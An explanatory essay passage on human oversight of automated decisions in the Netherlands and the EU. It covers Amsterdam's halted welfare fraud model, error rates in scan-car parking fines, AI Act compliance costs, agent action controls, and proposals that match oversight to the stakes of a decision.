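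In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, used the power that human command is supposed to secure and stopped the pilot. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Stopping the pilot did not end discrimination, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

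## What are the objections to human command?

Many Dutch councils enforce paid parking with scan cars, which read number plates and check them against a register of parking rights. If a driver seems not to have paid, the scan car photographs the vehicle and a person assesses the picture, as the Algorithm Register's *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle* describes for Maastricht. Scan cars lead to an estimated three to five million fines a year, of which more than 10% are wrong, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). DutchNews.nl blamed the technology in its headline, *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), although a person had assessed each case.

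An officer checking a scan car's photograph may not see a disabled driver's permit that a warden in the street can see behind the windscreen. If the photograph doesn't show the permit, looking at it for longer won't help and somebody has to change the process, which supports the case for human command. But the scan cars also illustrate critics' objections to the idea. The first is that it is hard to say who is in command of the cars.

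### Who is in command?

The council is legally responsible for the fines, but it usually buys the scanning service from a parking company. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that councils partly lose control over important safeguards this way. A member of parliament asked the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, whether so many errors made a human check necessary. Heerma (2026), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, replied that the councils in the study already had one and that it does not guarantee error-free fines. He left further measures to the councils, over which he has no general authority in this matter.

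Everyone involved could claim that people are in command, and a motorist could not sue anyone for failing to be in command. The best reply is to replace the phrase "human in command" with duties that name a person and a limit, which a court could enforce. For example, a by-law could require the alderman for traffic to approve the system in writing, have staff check a random sample of fines on the street every month, and suspend the system if more than 2% are wrong.

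The by-law would have to specify the right error rate. About one scan in 75 leads to a fine, so 75,000 scans produce about 1,000 fines, of which at least 100 are wrong. That is at least 10% of fines, but only about 0.13% of scans. Councils often judge the whole process by how accurately the cameras read number plates, which is a similar mistake to measuring errors against all scans. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants them to track the share of fines that are wrong instead.

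Precise duties only partly answer the objection, because the law rarely requires anyone to set such a limit. The decision to use a system at all is especially hard to challenge in court. A public body may fail the proportionality test, as the Dutch state did with SyRI, but a bank mostly judges for itself, in its impact assessment, whether a system is necessary.

### Whom does command protect?

A council can be fully in command of its scan cars and still treat motorists badly. It uses the cars to get more drivers to pay for parking, since they check far more vehicles than a warden can, but a motorist also wants not to be fined by mistake. Managers could be satisfied with meeting a 2% limit on mistaken fines, even though up to two in every hundred people fined had done nothing wrong.

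Those people now have to object, and many councils require them to pay while they wait for an answer. Heerma points out that motorists who win get their money back, but those who never object do not. If half of 400,000 wrongly fined motorists paid the usual €78.80, together they would lose almost €16 million a year.

Defenders of human command can reply that it was not meant to replace individual rights. The EU expert group's definition includes the power to override a single decision, and the GDPR and administrative law give people separate rights to be heard. The people affected can also take part in command through a works council or an elected assembly.

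This resolves the objection that nobody would hear the individual's case, provided the law keeps both layers. A conflict of interest remains, because the organisation that sets the acceptable error rate does not bear the consequences of the errors. The errors need not come from a profit motive, since they have persisted even though Dutch law forbids councils to earn more from these fines than they spend on enforcement. Suspending payment during an objection would give councils a stronger reason to prevent mistakes, because they would have to wait for their money.

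### What it costs, and who waits

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules at €100 million to €500 million, or up to 4 to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2 to 5% for verification. For a single company, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives a theoretical maximum of around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It notes that there were "no reliable calculations" because most of the Act did not yet apply.

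Other figures are higher. DataGuidance, a legal information service, cites a study for the Commission that estimated costs of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment. A critic of the Act warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business €400,000. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose study the critic had used, replied that an entirely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. It added that only a provider without any such system would pay the full amount.

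None of these estimates adequately accounts for wages, the main cost of serious human review. The €30,000 estimate includes human oversight, but it would cover only half of one reviewer's annual cost at €60,000, the rate the Commission uses for officials. At that rate, the welfare office that needed eight people to read 300 files a day would spend €480,000 a year. Critics are therefore right that careful review can cancel the savings from automation. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) identifies the same tension in the draft Act, which required intensive supervision of software that organisations buy because it makes decisions without them.

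Industry mostly objected to other costs in the debate on the Digital Omnibus. Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) complained of "disproportionate compliance burdens" and asked for a pause in the high-risk rules until August 2028. It also proposed that Article 22 of the GDPR cover only decisions that determine a person's legal status or contractual rights, or have a comparably significant and lasting impact. A bank could then argue that refusing a loan doesn't take away any right the applicant already had. In the Commission's survey of 44 companies and other organisations that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early, the most common complaints were unclear rules and missing guidance.

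The Commission expected its AI proposals to save €297 million to €433 million a year, but none of that would come from oversight itself, because deployers still have to assign trained and competent overseers. Between half and three quarters would come from dropping the duty to ensure staff's AI literacy, which the final law weakened but kept. Most of the rest would come from delaying the high-risk rules, on the assumption that compliance would cost 34% more without technical standards. The survey gives 34% if the two in five respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase, and 57% if they are left out.

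The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted only savings and left out costs to the public, to authorities, and to firms that had already prepared for the original deadline. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, also criticises the changes as more cosmetic than real.

Slow review also harms people who are waiting for a decision. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications a week and has four reviewers, who can each read 210 a week. The backlog grows by 160 a week, so after half a year a new applicant waits about five weeks for rent money. Good administration includes a decision within a reasonable time, so the delay is also a fundamental rights problem. In a hospital, requiring a doctor to confirm every scan that software marks as urgent does not protect patients if no doctor is on duty until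 morning.

The office could let software grant the 600 clearest applications at once, if the law allowed it. The reviewers would then have 21 minutes instead of ten for each of the other 400, and no backlog. If 3% of the automatic grants were wrong, 18 people a week would receive money they were not entitled to. The office would have to absorb most of that loss, since demanding the money back could do more harm than the wait. This arrangement is possible under human command, but not under a rule that a person must approve every decision.

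### Compared with what?

People also make biased and inconsistent decisions, so it is unfair to compare software with an ideal official. When Amsterdam stopped its welfare model, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased. Human command could make decisions worse if it set demanding conditions for software but none for the procedure used instead.

A fair comparison needs figures for the old procedure, which organisations often lack. Heerma could not compare councils' income from fines before and after they introduced scan cars, because the government does not know which councils use them or when they started. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that councils make mistakes more often with scan cars, but its main findings include no error rate for wardens on foot.

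The number of decisions matters as well as the error rate. A supplier says that a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. At one fine per 75 scans, that is 16 fines an hour, of which 1.6 are wrong if the error rate is 10%. Suppose a warden checks 100 vehicles an hour, fines the same share of them and gets 2% of the fines wrong. She issues one wrong fine about every 37 hours. The car's error rate is five times hers, but it issues sixty times as many wrong fines per hour because it also checks twelve times as many vehicles.

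Before they switch to software, the people in command should therefore measure how well the old procedure works and consider this in deciding whether to automate. But the old procedure cannot be the only standard. If caseworkers discriminate, software that discriminates slightly less is an improvement but may still be unlawful. A third option is for the office to use its data to find out where its caseworkers go wrong and train them.

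### Software that acts in long sequences

Capable models can be hard to explain, and people still disagree about whether to exclude opaque ones. Control is even harder with AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching registers, writing to people and updating files.

Suppose a bank's agent takes 200 steps to process a loan application. If an officer spent thirty seconds approving each step, she would need 100 minutes and might as well assess the application herself. But if nobody checks the steps, and each has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a mistake that no later step corrects, about 18% of applications would contain at least one mistake.

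*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes "action control", which applies when the agent acts. It separates what an agent may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. The bank could let its agent search and calculate freely, and require an officer's approval only before the agent refuses an applicant or reports a debt to a credit agency. The officer would then approve one or two actions instead of 200.

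This makes the work manageable, but the officer depends on a file that the agent has put together. If the agent added the debt of someone with the same name as the applicant at step 12, the refusal at step 200 will look well founded. She needs evidence the agent did not prepare, such as the original court record or a call to the applicant. Permissions can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to search the web and write notes could assemble a profile of an applicant's health, even though each step was within its limits.

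Outside supervisors face a similar problem of scale. The Commission planned 50 enforcement staff for at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more on large platforms. It said the rapid development of agents made the real number hard to estimate. Until regulators and organisations can test agents reliably, the feasibility objection is a strong reason to keep agents away from decisions that are hard to reverse.

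### Decisions that nobody should automate

Other critics think human command is too permissive because it allows systems to be used under human control when perhaps nobody should use them at all. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some AI practices, but with exceptions.

| Prohibited practice | What the Act still allows |
|---|---|
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm | Credit scoring with relevant financial data |
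| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Software that supports a person's assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and emotion recognition elsewhere, for example at borders |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and specific serious threats |

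The Act also bans harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, the untargeted collection of face images to build databases, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as religion. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment added further prohibitions. According to the Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, these cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

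In November 2021, over a hundred civil society organisations asked for wider bans, including on predictive policing, emotion recognition and some profiling in migration control. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a structural limit on automation as well as an individual right. If a company designs its service around automated decisions, it can later claim that automation is necessary to provide the service. EDRi fears that such decisions could become the default in credit and employment, and that human review at that scale would be largely symbolic.

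EDRi and industry critics both doubt that careful review is practical for very large numbers of decisions. EDRi concludes that organisations should automate less, while Meta wants fewer decisions to fall under Article 22.

A court can enforce a ban without judging how well an overseer works, and a ban does not depend on a deployer's assessment of its own system. A ban is also the only adequate answer when a practice would be unacceptable even if it were more accurate. For example, if a state scored citizens on their political loyalty, a careful reviewer would only make the scoring more reliable.

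But bans have loopholes and drawbacks too. The ban on crime prediction contains the word "solely", so a police force may try to avoid it by adding an officer to the process, just as a bank may add a clerk to avoid Article 22. A ban on all automated welfare decisions would also stop the welfare office from approving clear claims immediately. Lawmakers should therefore define a banned practice by what it does to people, whether or not a human takes part in the decision.

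In Catelijne Muller's original sense of human command, citizens and legislators decide "if, when and how" to use AI, so a ban is an exercise of human command. The criticism applies much more to the version in which each organisation decides for itself.

### Matching control to the stakes

Several proposals combine the oversight models according to risk. According to Griesel and Matschak, the EU's expert group took this view in 2019 and held that more extensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision. This works for errors that tests can find, but testing cannot replace a hearing for someone whose circumstances are not recorded in any database.

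The following allocation applies the idea to three decisions. It is a proposal, and only parts of it are existing law.

| | Parking fine | Loan | Asylum claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake to the person | Usually €78.80 plus the parking charge | Perhaps a home or a business | Possibly return to persecution |
| What software may decide alone | That a car has paid | That an applicant gets the loan | Nothing |
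| What a person decides | Every fine, with a visit to the car in doubtful cases | Every refusal, after contacting the applicant | Every claim, after an interview |
| What follows an objection | Payment stops until the council answers | A second officer reviews the refusal | A court hears the appeal |
| What people in command do | Suspend the system if too many sampled fines are wrong | Compare refusals and defaults across groups | Approve each tool and ban credibility scores |
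| Staff time per 1,000 cases | 42 hours | 133 hours | 20,000 hours |

The staff times are based on assumptions. For parking, an officer spends one minute on each photograph, and a warden spends 15 minutes on each of the 100 doubtful cases. For loans, software approves 600 applicants and officers spend 20 minutes on each of the other 400. For asylum, officials spend 20 hours on each claim. At €30 an hour, the work costs an average of €1.25 per parking case, €4 per loan application and €600 per asylum claim.

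For parking fines, sending someone to the car matters more than spending more time at the screen, because a visit supplies information that the photograph lacks. Only a limited number of Dutch councils still do this. For loans, the bank has to monitor automatic approvals too, since a loan that the borrower cannot repay also harms her.

The Commission wrote in 2021 that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker on asylum claims. That was a policy statement, and it leaves room for software that helps an official. A tool that finds reports about the applicant's home region may be useful if the official reads them. A credibility score would be far more dangerous, because it could settle the question the interview is meant to answer.

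Sorting decisions by type still misjudges some people. Scan car fines arrive by post, so a nurse who parks outside the same clinic every night may collect five fines, €394 in total, before she opens the first letter. That can put someone on a low income into debt. The council should hold back a second fine for the same car until the driver has had time to receive the first.
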